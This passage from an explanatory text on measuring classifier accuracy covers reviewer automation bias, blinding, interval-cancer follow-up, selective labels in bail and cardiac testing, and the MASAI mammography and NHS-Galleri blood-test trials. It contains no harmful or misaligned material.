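Training in the use of AI does not remove the effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors who had completed a course on using language models. They randomly assigned the doctors to see either error-free advice from a model or advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The doctors' diagnostic scores averaged 85 percent with the error-free advice and 73 percent with the flawed advice. The comparison does not show how they would have scored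 without advice, so part of the gap may be help from the correct advice.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides the closest evidence on evaluation itself. The researchers had 410 people label texts for subjective qualities, some with a language model's suggested labels and some without. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster, and people adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. Language models scored significantly higher when the researchers treated the assisted labels as the truth.

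The design of the review form may also affect reviewers' judgments. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions. Participants who had to correct each error they reported put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. Many real review systems similarly make rejecting a flag more work than accepting it, since investigators must often justify a rejection in writing but can accept a flag with a click. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably, but a reviewer who distrusts a system too much can also reject correct flags.

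Reviewers who accept wrong flags inflate measured precision, just as chance agreement made the phone links look better than they were. For the classifier in the million-person example, reviewers who accept every correct flag and three in ten wrong ones would report a precision of 52 percent instead of 31. Such reviewers can also bias prediction-powered inference. In the earlier example, the experts disagreed with the model about 41 of 400 flags. If they had seen the model's labels and adopted them in half of those cases, the estimate would become less accurate, moving from 31 to 33 percent, even though its margin of error would shrink from 3.1 points to 2.2.

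### Blinding

Blinding means that reviewers judge each case without knowing whether the classifier flagged it. If the queue contains only flagged cases, reviewers know this even when the scores are hidden. The evaluator therefore has to mix in unflagged cases, remove any highlighting or explanation the software has added, and shuffle the order. The unflagged cases can be the random sample the evaluator also needs to estimate sensitivity, but some should closely resemble the flagged cases, or reviewers may be able to guess which are which.

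The crash-report study did much of this. Coders saw only the text, in shuffled order, and two of them independently read the same 229 reports. On the 212 reports where both gave a definite answer, their kappa was 0.94. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. They gave opposite answers only five times, always on reports where the model's classification was also uncertain. The main figures exclude 15 reports that coders marked as uncertain. When the researchers counted every uncertain report in the least favourable way, specificity among the keyword hits fell from 100 to 97 percent.

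Reviewers are more likely to miss true cases when the queue contains few of them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. Someone who reads 3,000 unflagged files may therefore overlook the two or three cases the classifier missed. Evaluators can measure this by adding known positives to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

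Some reviewers need the machine's output to do their work, for example when software has marked one spot on a large scan. They can record one judgement before they see the mark and another afterwards, a procedure forensic scientists call linear sequential unmasking. The first judgement gives a blinded estimate, and the changes between the two, including any correct rejections that became acceptances, show how strongly the machine influenced the reviewer.

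Blinding prevents the machine's answer from influencing reviewers, but it does not catch mistakes that people and the machine make for the same reason. A reviewer who compares a blurred street image with a custody photograph may be misled by the same resemblance that misled the software, even without knowing there was an alert. Checking the person's identity another way, as the barcodes did for the volunteers, would reveal the error.

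## Follow-up over time and outcomes hidden by decisions

Some labels become known if evaluators wait. A cancer that a screening test misses will usually cause symptoms eventually, so later medical records can show how many cancers the test missed without anyone doing biopsies on people who tested negative. Waiting doesn't help if acting on the flag hides the outcome, as when a judge keeps a defendant in jail and no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

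### Interval cancers as a measure of misses

After a screening round, doctors give flagged people further tests, including biopsies where needed. For everyone else, evaluators search cancer registries for later diagnoses. A cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next round is called an interval cancer and counts as a miss. The cut-off depends on the programme. *Methodological issues for determining intervals of subsequent cancer screening* explains that if people attend every two years, a cancer diagnosed more than two years after a negative screen is not an interval cancer.

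Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, used this method on 257,671 mammograms from southern Denmark. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and an experienced colleague settled disagreements. They flagged 6,861 mammograms, and further tests found 1,479 cancers. Another 562 cancers appeared within two years, including 30 in women the radiologists had flagged but in whom further tests had not found cancer. Counting those 30 as correct flags, the radiologists' sensitivity was 1,509 out of 2,041, or 74 percent, and their precision was 1,509 out of 6,861, or 22 percent.

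### How long to wait

The accuracy assessment interval is the period after a screening test that evaluators use to estimate the test's accuracy. If it is too short, some missed cancers will not yet have caused symptoms, and if it is too long, the count of misses will wrongly include cancers that began after the test.

Suppose 100 women have cancer when they are screened, and the test flags 80 of them. The other 20 cancers surface gradually, along with new ones:

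| Interval | Missed cancers that have surfaced | New cancers that have surfaced | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 years | 14 | 5 | 81% |
| 3 years | 17 | 14 | 72% |

The true sensitivity is 80 percent. The two-year figure is close only because it omits 6 missed cancers that have not yet been diagnosed and wrongly includes 5 new ones, and these errors nearly cancel. A registry would show only the totals of 9, 19 and 31, so evaluators could not tell which follow-up interval was best.

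The choice of follow-up interval makes a large difference to sensitivity in the Danish data. Only 170 of the 562 interval cancers appeared within 12 months, so with a 12-month interval the radiologists' sensitivity would have been 91 percent instead of 74 percent. Precision would have barely changed, from 22.0 to 21.8 percent, because further tests soon after screening had already settled whether most flagged women had cancer.

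The follow-up interval can also determine which of two classifiers looks better. Elhakim and colleagues ran a commercial AI system, Transpara, on the same mammograms and set its threshold to match the first radiologist's two-year sensitivity of 63.7 percent. By their counts, the radiologist would have had the higher sensitivity with a 12-month interval, at 77 percent to the AI's 73 percent. When they also counted cancers found at the next screening round or up to seven years later, the AI had the higher sensitivity.

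Evaluators usually follow people until the next screening round is due, so the follow-up period varies between countries. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* counted interval cancers over three years in the UK and two in Hungary. The count may also depend on how complete the records are. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, a study of English screening, found 2.0 interval cancers per 1,000 women over three years, while the Danish study found 2.2 per 1,000 mammograms over two. The English women may have had a lower risk of cancer or better screening, or their records may have missed some diagnoses. Any missing diagnoses would make the English sensitivity estimate of about 82 percent too high.

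For some tests, the length of follow-up also affects precision. *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test* reports on a blood test that screens for many cancers at once. Of 287 people with a positive result, 173 had a cancer diagnosis within 12 months, a precision of 60 percent. The other 114 count as false positives, although some may have had tumours too small for doctors to find. If 14 of them had cancer when they took the test, the true precision would be 65 percent. The reported sensitivity of 39 percent could be too high, because cancers that the test missed may take more than a year to cause symptoms.

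### Slow cancers and overdiagnosis

Dividing the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers has another weakness. Screening finds some slow-growing cancers that would not have caused symptoms for many years. Each one counts as a success, but would not have surfaced in time to count as a failure if the test had missed it.

*Sensitivity of latex agglutination faecal occult blood test in the Florence District* compares this calculation with an alternative for a bowel cancer test. Screening found 65 cancers, and 6 interval cancers appeared in the first year, which gives a sensitivity of 92 percent. The alternative, called the incidence method, compares interval cancers with the number expected without screening:

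sensitivity = 1 − (interval cancers ÷ cancers expected without screening)

This gave 83 percent, which implies that about 35 cancers would have surfaced in that year without screening, fewer than the 65 screening found. With two years of follow-up and 16 interval cancers, the two methods gave 80 and 72 percent.

The incidence method avoids the bias from slow-growing cancers, but it needs an estimate of how many cancers would have appeared without screening. In the Florence study, this estimate came from the general population. If people who attend screening have a higher risk of cancer than those who don't, the method underestimates sensitivity.

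Some cancers found at screening would never have caused symptoms, which is known as overdiagnosis. The biopsy is correct and the flag counts as correct, but the patient gains nothing and may go through surgery. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 women, biopsies confirm 200 cancers, and 40 of those would never have caused harm. Precision is 20 percent for all cancers but 16 percent for those that would have caused harm. A new classifier that finds more harmless cancers will therefore appear to have better precision and sensitivity.

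Nobody can tell which 40 women were overdiagnosed, because treatment prevents us from seeing what would have happened without it. Researchers can estimate the number only by comparing groups. Interval cancers are of limited use for this, because a cancer that never causes symptoms cannot become an interval cancer. *Reducing overdiagnosis by polygenic risk-stratified screening*, a Finnish study of prostate screening, notes that its estimate of sensitivity from interval cancers therefore applies only to cancers that were not overdiagnosed.

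### Flags that only the AI raised

Follow-up can also underestimate a new classifier's precision. In a retrospective study, developers run their software on old images after doctors have decided whom to test. If the software flags a woman whom the radiologists passed as normal, nobody recalls or biopsies her. Unless her cancer surfaces during follow-up, the flag counts as false even if it was right.

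In the Danish study, the radiologists' joint decision caught all 1,479 cancers found at screening by definition, because doctors found those cancers by following up the radiologists' own flags. The AI could at best match that result, and it flagged 1,162 of those cancers. At the same threshold, it flagged about 10,300 mammograms in total, of which 1,301 counted as correct, a precision of 12.6 percent. The first radiologist's precision was 18.7 percent.

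If biopsies of women flagged only by the AI had found another 100 cancers, the AI's precision would have risen to 13.5 percent and its sensitivity from 64 to 65 percent. The first radiologist's sensitivity would have fallen to 61 percent, assuming the radiologist had missed all 100. A modest number of hidden cancers could therefore change which of the two has the higher sensitivity. Such a number is much less likely to explain the gap in precision, since the AI would need more than 600 extra cancers to match the radiologist's precision.

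The comparison is also biased in the AI's favour because it counts every flagged interval cancer as a correct flag. The AI flagged 139 of these cancers, while the first radiologist flagged 39. Some of those women may have had no cancer at the time of the screen, and nobody checked whether the AI had marked the right part of the breast. Elhakim and colleagues cite a study of an older version of the software. Among the interval cancers that it marked and that showed at least minimal signs on the original mammogram, it located only 58 percent correctly. If only 58 percent of the 139 flags were counted as correct, the AI's precision would be 12.0 percent.

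Elhakim and colleagues think that on balance their study may underestimate the AI, but they cannot measure either bias. To do that, they would have to follow up the AI's flags when it raised them, as a prospective trial can. In Sweden's randomised MASAI trial, for example, radiologists who read mammograms with AI support found more cancers than standard double reading did.

### Bail and the missing outcomes

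American bail decisions produce selective labels, as refused loans do, because a court learns whether a defendant returns only if a judge releases them before trial. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named the problem in their 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*.

Suppose an algorithm flags defendants who are likely to miss court. Its precision is the share of flagged defendants who would miss court if released, but the outcome is known only for those a judge released. Judges see things the algorithm does not, such as a supportive family in the courtroom. If they use that information well, the flagged defendants they release are less likely to miss court than the ones they detain, so precision measured on the released defendants is too low.

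Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences in judges' leniency to compare an algorithm's decisions with a judge's. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 70 of 100. The evaluator takes the lenient judge's 90, removes the 20 whom the algorithm rates riskiest, and compares the remaining 70 with the stricter judge's 70. If fewer of the algorithm's 70 missed court, the algorithm did better at the same release rate. The comparison is fair if both judges received similar defendants, but how the 10 defendants detained by the lenient judge would have behaved remains unknown.

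Estimating precision requires a further step. Suppose three judges receive similar defendants and the algorithm flags some of each judge's cases:

| Judge | Share of flagged defendants released | Share of those released who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 40% |
| Moderate | 70% | 46% |
| Lenient | 90% | 52% |

If each judge has the same number of flagged defendants, 47 percent of those released miss court. But the share rises by 6 points for every 20-point increase in a judge's release rate. If that trend continues, it would reach 55 percent for a judge who released everyone, which would be the algorithm's precision. Only a tenth of the lenient judge's flagged defendants have missing outcomes, so that judge's cases alone are enough to place precision between 47 and 57 percent.

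*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) applied this reasoning to 595,186 New York City cases and 268 judges. Following a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers trained an algorithm on released defendants and had it recommend release for 73 percent of defendants, the city's actual rate. By extrapolating to a "supremely lenient" judge, they estimated that 34.6 percent of white defendants and 43.6 percent of Black defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released. The algorithm's sensitivity, meaning the share of these would-be violators it recommended detaining, was about 35 percent for white defendants and 51 percent for Black defendants.

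The same estimates imply a precision of about 64 percent if the two groups were equally large. True flags made up 12.0 percent of white defendants and 22.3 percent of Black defendants, which would average to 17.2 percent of all defendants. Dividing that by the 27 percent of defendants the algorithm recommended detaining gives the precision.

The method depends on several assumptions. Cases must reach judges more or less at random, which Arnold and colleagues checked within courts and time periods. Judges must affect the outcome only through their release decisions, so the estimate would be wrong if lenient judges also arranged closer supervision. The trend must continue beyond the most lenient judges, which nobody can check directly. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that the assignment of cases to decision-makers can give exact answers under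 strong assumptions but only ranges under weaker ones.

A randomised trial can avoid extrapolation if the aim is only to compare two ways of making decisions. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues for human decision-makers with and without AI advice. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each arrangement, and the officers with AI advice lend to 50 more people who repay than the officers without it. Since both groups of applicants should contain about the same number of people who would repay, the officers with advice must have wrongly refused about 50 fewer. The trial measures this difference but not how many applicants who would have repaid were refused in either group, so the precision of the refusals remains unknown. For an AI system that would decide alone, the trial can only give a range.

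### When every flag leads to action

Leniency designs work only if at least one decision-maker sometimes disregards a flag. If every judge detained every flagged defendant, the table of judges would contain no outcomes, and the data would be compatible with any precision from 0 to 100 percent, even with more judges or more years of records.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes how this arises even before anyone uses an algorithm. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so the records contain no outcomes for such defendants, and weighting cannot make up for the missing data.

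De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating consistent expert decisions as the true labels. They tried this on 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Pennsylvania, where the outcome was known only if a call worker had sent the case for investigation. They labelled a call as a non-case if workers would almost always have dismissed calls of that type. This may be a sensible way to train a model if the experts are good, but it is circular as evidence of precision because it assumes that the consistent decisions were right. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts can also be consistent because they share a misconception.

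A classifier can cause the same problem if staff follow it closely, because the differences between lenient and strict decision-makers then disappear. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model accepts only one kind of applicant and all of them turn out well, so the new data look perfect.

Leaving some flagged cases alone would reveal the missing outcomes. If these are expensive to collect, *Hidden Tails* (2026) proposes ranking groups of cases by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost. Where ignoring a correct flag could lead to deaths, an organisation needs another way to find out whether flags are correct, preferably before acting on them.

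### Heart patients whom doctors did not test

In medicine, selective labels often arise because doctors test only the patients they are worried about. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found that such selective testing can make a model look useful among tested patients while ranking untested patients in the wrong order.

They studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that includes heart attacks and unstable angina. Doctors can confirm it with cardiac catheterisation, passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries. The models' only input was an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Some forms of the syndrome change the ECG in recognisable ways, but unstable angina can leave it normal.

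The data came from emergency visits to an American hospital. Doctors performed catheterisation within ten days of 2,437 visits. For another 65,854 visits, patients had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. Schubert and colleagues trained three ECG models on the catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery. They treated either procedure as a sign of the syndrome. Among catheterised patients, the models' areas under the curve were between 0.74 and 0.77, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

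Untested patients had no such label, so the researchers used major cardiovascular events within 30 days, including deaths. Against that outcome, the three models' results were 0.48, 0.42 and 0.38. Patients given higher scores were less likely to have an event than patients given lower scores, by a margin that ranged from slight (0.48) to clear (0.38).

Invented numbers can illustrate the explanation that Schubert and colleagues propose. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a form of heart disease that does not affect the ECG. Doctors test 90 percent of patients with an abnormal ECG, whether or not they have this disease. Among patients with a normal ECG, doctors test 60 percent of those with the disease, because of symptoms or blood results, and 2 percent of those without it.

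| | Abnormal ECG | Normal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the invisible disease, all patients | 10% | 10% |
| Share among tested patients | 10% | 77% |
| Share among untested patients | 10% | 4% |

A model trained on tested patients will learn that a normal ECG is a strong sign of this disease. That is true of tested patients only because doctors had other reasons to test them. Among untested patients, a normal ECG means a lower risk.

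To examine this, Schubert and colleagues trained further models on a Chinese dataset of 19,955 ECGs from patients who had all had catheterisation. Each model learned to recognise a different diagnosis, and the researchers then applied it to the untested American patients:

| Diagnosis the model learned | Area under the curve for that diagnosis, Chinese patients | Area under the curve for 30-day events, untested American patients |
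|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with a blocked artery | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG change (STEMI) | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Heart attack without that change (NSTEMI) | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Unstable angina | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The combined model did badly largely because unstable angina made up about 70 percent of its positive training cases. Suppose a hospital flagged the tenth of untested patients with the highest scores. Among those the blocked-artery model would flag, 30.5 percent had an event within 30 days. Among those the unstable angina model would flag, 5.7 percent did, less than half the average of about 13 percent.

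In a simulation where doctors tested selectively and 70 percent of cases were undetectable from the model's inputs, the area under the curve among untested patients was 0.38. Reweighting the training data using only those inputs did not change it. Reweighting with the true probability of testing, which also depended on a clinical sign missing from the inputs, raised it to 0.64. Training only on the detectable form of disease ranked patients equally well and did not require knowing why doctors had tested them.

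The simulation shows that the mechanism can reverse a ranking, but the patient data are weaker evidence that it did so here. The outcome changed along with the population, from stents and surgery to 30-day events, some of which had nothing to do with a missed coronary syndrome. This change of outcome may explain part of the reversal, because the unstable angina model also tended to rank catheterised patients who had 30-day events below those who did not, with an area under the curve of 0.40. Doctors diagnose unstable angina when blood tests show no damage to the heart muscle, but most of the 30-day events involved such damage. A model that recognises unstable angina would therefore tend to give those patients low scores even if doctors had tested everyone.

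## Randomised trials of screening with machine classifiers

Nobody knew how accurate the heart models' scores were for untested patients, because doctors had never established which of those patients had the disease. Researchers can run a randomised trial without this information, because they compare whole groups of people and don't need to determine whether each flag is correct.

Investigators randomly assign people to two groups, screen one group with the classifier and the other without it, and count later outcomes such as advanced cancers or deaths. If the groups are large, both start with about the same number of undetected cancers, so a big enough difference in later outcomes can be attributed to the difference in screening. The investigators don't need to know who had cancer at the start, as long as they record outcomes equally well in both groups.

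This kind of comparison measures benefit, meaning whether using a classifier makes people better off, rather than accuracy, meaning whether its flags are correct. A correct cancer flag helps a patient only if it leads doctors to find the cancer sooner and if earlier treatment works better. Two large trials that reported in 2026 show how much accuracy and benefit can differ.

### AI-supported mammography in Sweden

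The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to one of two ways of having their mammograms read. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

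The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, the cancers that surface after a negative screen.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening (implied by the sensitivity) | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so it tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a tolerable amount, which the investigators set in advance at 20 percent. This was a sensible test because AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, and a health service might accept roughly equal performance in return. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that interval is just below 1.20, so AI-supported reading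 met the non-inferiority criterion.

The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. The confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The p-value was 0.41, so if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten. Yet AusDoc's headline attributes a 12 percent cut to AI, as does *MASAI RCT* (2026) by ScreenPoint Medical, the software's vendor. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, went further and wrote of "significant decreases". Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* accurately gives the counts, 82 and 93, but "12 per cent fewer" describes these two groups of women and is a weak guide to results in other groups.

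The same caution applies to the reported 27 percent reduction in the more aggressive interval cancers, of which there were 43 in the AI group and 59 in the control group. By a rough calculation, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in nine, and this was one of several subtypes the investigators compared. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only.

The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031) but harder to interpret. Most of the improvement came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78 percent. Part of the gain may therefore come from detecting slow-growing cancers, which raise measured sensitivity when screening finds them but, when missed, rarely cause symptoms soon enough to be counted as interval cancers.

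Randomisation helps to show how much this matters. The two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance may explain some of the difference of 65. The rest are cancers that women in the control group also had but that nobody had yet found, and there are two ways to count them:

- If all 65 would eventually have caused harm, the control group's figure is too generous. Double reading found 262 of about 420 cancers, a sensitivity of 62 percent, and the advantage of AI is larger than reported.
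- If all 65 were overdiagnosed, they should not count as successes. AI-supported reading then found 273 of 355 harmful cancers, or 77 percent, and its advantage over double reading shrinks to about three points.

The truth is probably between the two. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. This is evidence against most of the extra cancers being overdiagnosed. However, Lund University describes the extra cancers as mostly small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and some cancers of that kind also grow slowly.

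The reported rates imply a precision of about 30 percent with AI support and 25 percent without it. The 30 percent figure is the precision of radiologists working with the software, not of the software's own scores, so a hospital that let the software recall women by itself could not rely on it.

### A blood test that was right about half the time

The second trial, NHS-Galleri, tested Galleri, a blood test made by the American company GRAIL. Its classifier uses patterns of methylation, chemical tags on DNA that differ between cancerous and healthy cells, to predict whether a person has cancer and where in the body it is. The test reads these patterns from fragments of DNA in the blood. About 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 in England gave blood once a year for three years. According to NHS-Galleri's *Who received a blood test?*, the laboratory tested samples from only half of them, and only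 people with a positive result were notified.

GRAIL (2026) reports a precision of 52.0 percent and a specificity of 99.55 percent. This precision is good for screening and far above that of a first reading in mammography. But the trial's main purpose was to find out whether testing reduced the number of people diagnosed at stage III or IV, when cancer is harder to treat. The investigators hoped for a fall of 20 percent across 12 types of cancer that cause many deaths, including lung, bowel and pancreatic cancer.

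There was no fall. Lopes, in *NHS-Galleri*, gives the counts as 706 late-stage cancers in the tested group and 688 in the control group. The rate ratio was 1.03, and its confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than 8 percent over the period of the trial. GRAIL's results by round are more mixed:

| | Stage III and IV, tested group relative to control | Stage IV only |
|---|---|---|
| All three rounds | 1.03 (0.92 to 1.14) | 0.86 (0.744 to 0.998) |
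| First round | 1.19 (0.98 to 1.43) | 0.91 (0.71 to 1.18) |
| Second round | 0.95 (0.77 to 1.17) | 0.78 (0.57 to 1.06) |
| Third round | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.07) | 0.74 (0.57 to 0.95) |

Stage IV diagnoses fell by 14 percent. GRAIL calls the stage IV results "nominally statistically significant", while Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test*, writes that the fall was not significant. Taken alone, it just passes the usual threshold, since the upper limit of the confidence interval is 0.998, just below 1. But it was a secondary outcome in a trial that did not meet its primary outcome, and a trial with many secondary outcomes will often produce one such result by chance.

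GRAIL suggests that the test found some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have been found at stage IV, and that it also found stage III cancers while similar ones in the control group were still undiagnosed. If so, the control group should catch up as more of its cancers cause symptoms. This hypothesis is reasonable, and further follow-up can test it. NHS-Galleri's *Did the test help find cancer early?* is more reserved. It says that the trial's researchers are not yet sure why stage IV fell when the combined total did not, and that they will look again with another 12 months of data.

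GRAIL also argues that the second and third rounds are the best guide to a permanent programme, because the first round picks up cancers that have built up over years. This has some merit, but the later rounds can mislead when read alone. Some cancers that the test found in the first round would otherwise have appeared in the second or third. Finding them early raises the first round's figure and lowers the later ones, even if the total stays the same. It is therefore fairer to compare all three rounds together.

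Critics doubt that a change of stage, even if real, would be enough to show benefit. Richard Houlston, a cancer geneticist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from GRAIL on the topline findings*, called the secondary findings "hypothesis-generating, not proof of benefit" and added that more early diagnoses can reflect overdiagnosis. According to Levin-Scherz, an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* gave "an unambiguous 'no'" to the question of whether the test was ready for population-wide screening. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration were divided, and McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* reports that one of them changed his vote twice.

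ecancer's *ASCO 2026* (2026) reports 3,637 cancers of all types in the trial's tested group and 3,400 in the control group. The difference of 237 is about a quarter of the 937 cancers that doctors diagnosed after a positive result, so roughly three in four of those 937 would have been found during the trial anyway, though probably later. The true excess could be anywhere from about 70 to 400. Nobody yet knows whether the extra cancers were caught early or were overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. Duffy, in *Authors' response*, points out for breast screening that telling these apart by counting cancers takes long follow-up. If the extra cancers were all caught early, the control group's total should eventually catch up, so a gap that remains for many years would mean some were overdiagnosed.

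An accurate test can fail to reduce late-stage cancer, for example because it misses too many cancers. Galleri detected only 54.7 percent of the 12 chosen types. To reach the 20 percent target at that sensitivity, doctors would have had to diagnose, before stage III, more than a third of the detected cancers that were heading for a late-stage diagnosis. Precision does not measure whether they did, because a flag counts as correct whether the tumour is at stage I or stage IV.

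Before the trial ended, NHS England described the test's first-year accuracy as high in *An update on the ongoing NHS-Galleri trial*. It still declined to speed up the test's introduction because those data did not address the trial's primary outcome, and the final result supports that decision.

### How the trial counted flags without a diagnosis

Of all 1,801 people who had a positive result, 937 were diagnosed with cancer, which gives the 52 percent figure. NHS-Galleri's *How accurate was the test?* likewise defines precision as the share of people with a positive result who were diagnosed with cancer. Anyone who had a positive result but did not complete the follow-up tests therefore counts as a false positive, unless doctors diagnosed cancer in some other way.

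This way of counting gives a lower bound on precision. If 100 of the 864 people without a diagnosis never finished their tests, and half of them had cancer, the true precision would be 55 percent. An investigator who excluded those 100 people would also get 55 percent here, but couldn't know whether it was right.

Doctors may also have missed cancers in some people who completed every test. They chose scans and other tests according to where the classifier predicted the cancer was, and GRAIL warns that further tests can fail to confirm a cancer because it is in a different part of the body from the one predicted. One of the classifier's top two predicted locations was correct for 92.5 percent of the cancers that doctors found, but doctors were less likely to find a cancer if they had looked in the wrong place. The location figure therefore has its own verification bias and may be too high.

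The figures also depend on whether one counts tests or people. The 0.91 percent positive rate implies about 198,000 tests, nearly three for each person in the tested group. Over the whole trial, about one in 40 of these people had a positive result, and about one in 80 had a positive result without a cancer diagnosis. The specificity of 99.55 percent applies to a single test, so people without cancer who are screened every year face a 0.45 percent risk of a false positive each time.

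Precision also fell after the first round, as expected from the base-rate effect. It was 58 percent in the first round, when the test could find cancers that had built up over years, so it must have been below 52 percent in the later rounds combined. A health service that measured precision only in the first year of screening would overestimate it for later years.

### The same test in three kinds of study

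Galleri's sensitivity was lower in ordinary screening than in selected patients. *Clinical validation of a targeted methylation-based multi-cancer early detection test* (Klein, Richards and colleagues, 2021) used a case-control design. GRAIL later ran PATHFINDER 2, the study with 287 positive results described earlier, which tested nearly 36,000 North Americans aged 50 and over who had no symptoms.

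| Study | Who took the test | Sensitivity, all cancers | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | 2,823 people with cancer and 1,254 without | 51.5% | 99.5% |
| PATHFINDER 2 | Screened volunteers in North America | 39% | 99.6% |
| NHS-Galleri | Screened volunteers in England | 30.7% | 99.55% |

Specificity hardly changed between the first study and the last, but sensitivity fell by two fifths, mainly, it seems, because the cancers were different. Klein and colleagues found that the test detected 17 percent of stage I cancers and 90 percent of stage IV cancers. Screening looks for cancers that nobody has noticed yet, which tend to be smaller than those in patients who already have a diagnosis and so release less DNA into the blood.

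Part of the fall in sensitivity comes from a change of definition. In the case-control study, everyone in the cancer group had cancer when they gave blood. The two screening studies counted every cancer diagnosed in the following 12 months, some of which may have been tiny or absent at the time of the test. The number of rounds also matters. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports sensitivities between 26.7 and 37.2 percent in the three rounds of the English trial, so the best round came close to the sensitivity in PATHFINDER 2.

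A planner who relied on the case-control sensitivity of 51.5 percent would have overestimated the test's precision. The English figures imply about 3,050 cancers within 12 months of a test. The planner would have expected the test to detect about 1,570 of them, but it detected 937. Expected precision would have been about 65 percent, but it was 52 percent.

### What trials cost and where they cannot be used

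Trials of rare outcomes have to be very large. MASAI included almost 106,000 women but recorded only 175 interval cancers. If AI support reduces interval cancers by 12 percent, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the reduction.

These trials also take years. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. NHS-Galleri's researchers do not expect to look at cancer deaths for a few years (*What happens next?*, 2026). Developers may have changed the classifier by the time results are available. GRAIL lists as uncertain whether NHS-Galleri's results apply to the commercial version of Galleri and to the version submitted to the American regulator.

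One response is to measure an outcome that occurs sooner than death. GRAIL's *An Assault On Cancer Screening Will Not Win The War on Cancer* argues that trials large enough to measure deaths from all causes are "not feasible" for such tests, and that trials measuring a fall in late-stage cancer can establish that the tests work, at a fraction of the cost. The cost argument is sound, but a change in stage is only indirect evidence of longer life. Before the results came out, *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* modelled the English trial and predicted 6 to 23 percent fewer late-stage cancers but only 6 to 9 percent fewer cancer deaths over five years. On those estimates, even a large fall in late-stage diagnoses might save relatively few lives.

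Trials are sometimes practical outside medicine. A city could switch on gunshot alerts in randomly chosen districts and compare how many shooting victims die there and elsewhere, without establishing whether any particular alert was triggered by a real shot. That would show whether the alerts save lives, but not how precise they are or how many people police stopped because of a false alert.

In other uses, randomising would be unethical because it would mean choosing at random which flagged people to imprison or attack. Waiting for outcomes may be no better, since an attack destroys the evidence of what the person would have done, and a wrongly flagged person cannot be compensated afterwards. An average benefit across the population would not by itself justify the screening either, because the people harmed by false flags are usually not the ones who benefit.

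## Operating records of deployed systems

When nobody can run a trial, analysts usually rely on the logs that operators already keep, which list each flag, what staff did about it and any complaints that followed. These logs cover every flag under real conditions and cost little extra, but they include an error only if somebody notices it and writes it down. Any precision figure computed from them therefore depends on what the analyst assumes about the flags about which nobody wrote anything.

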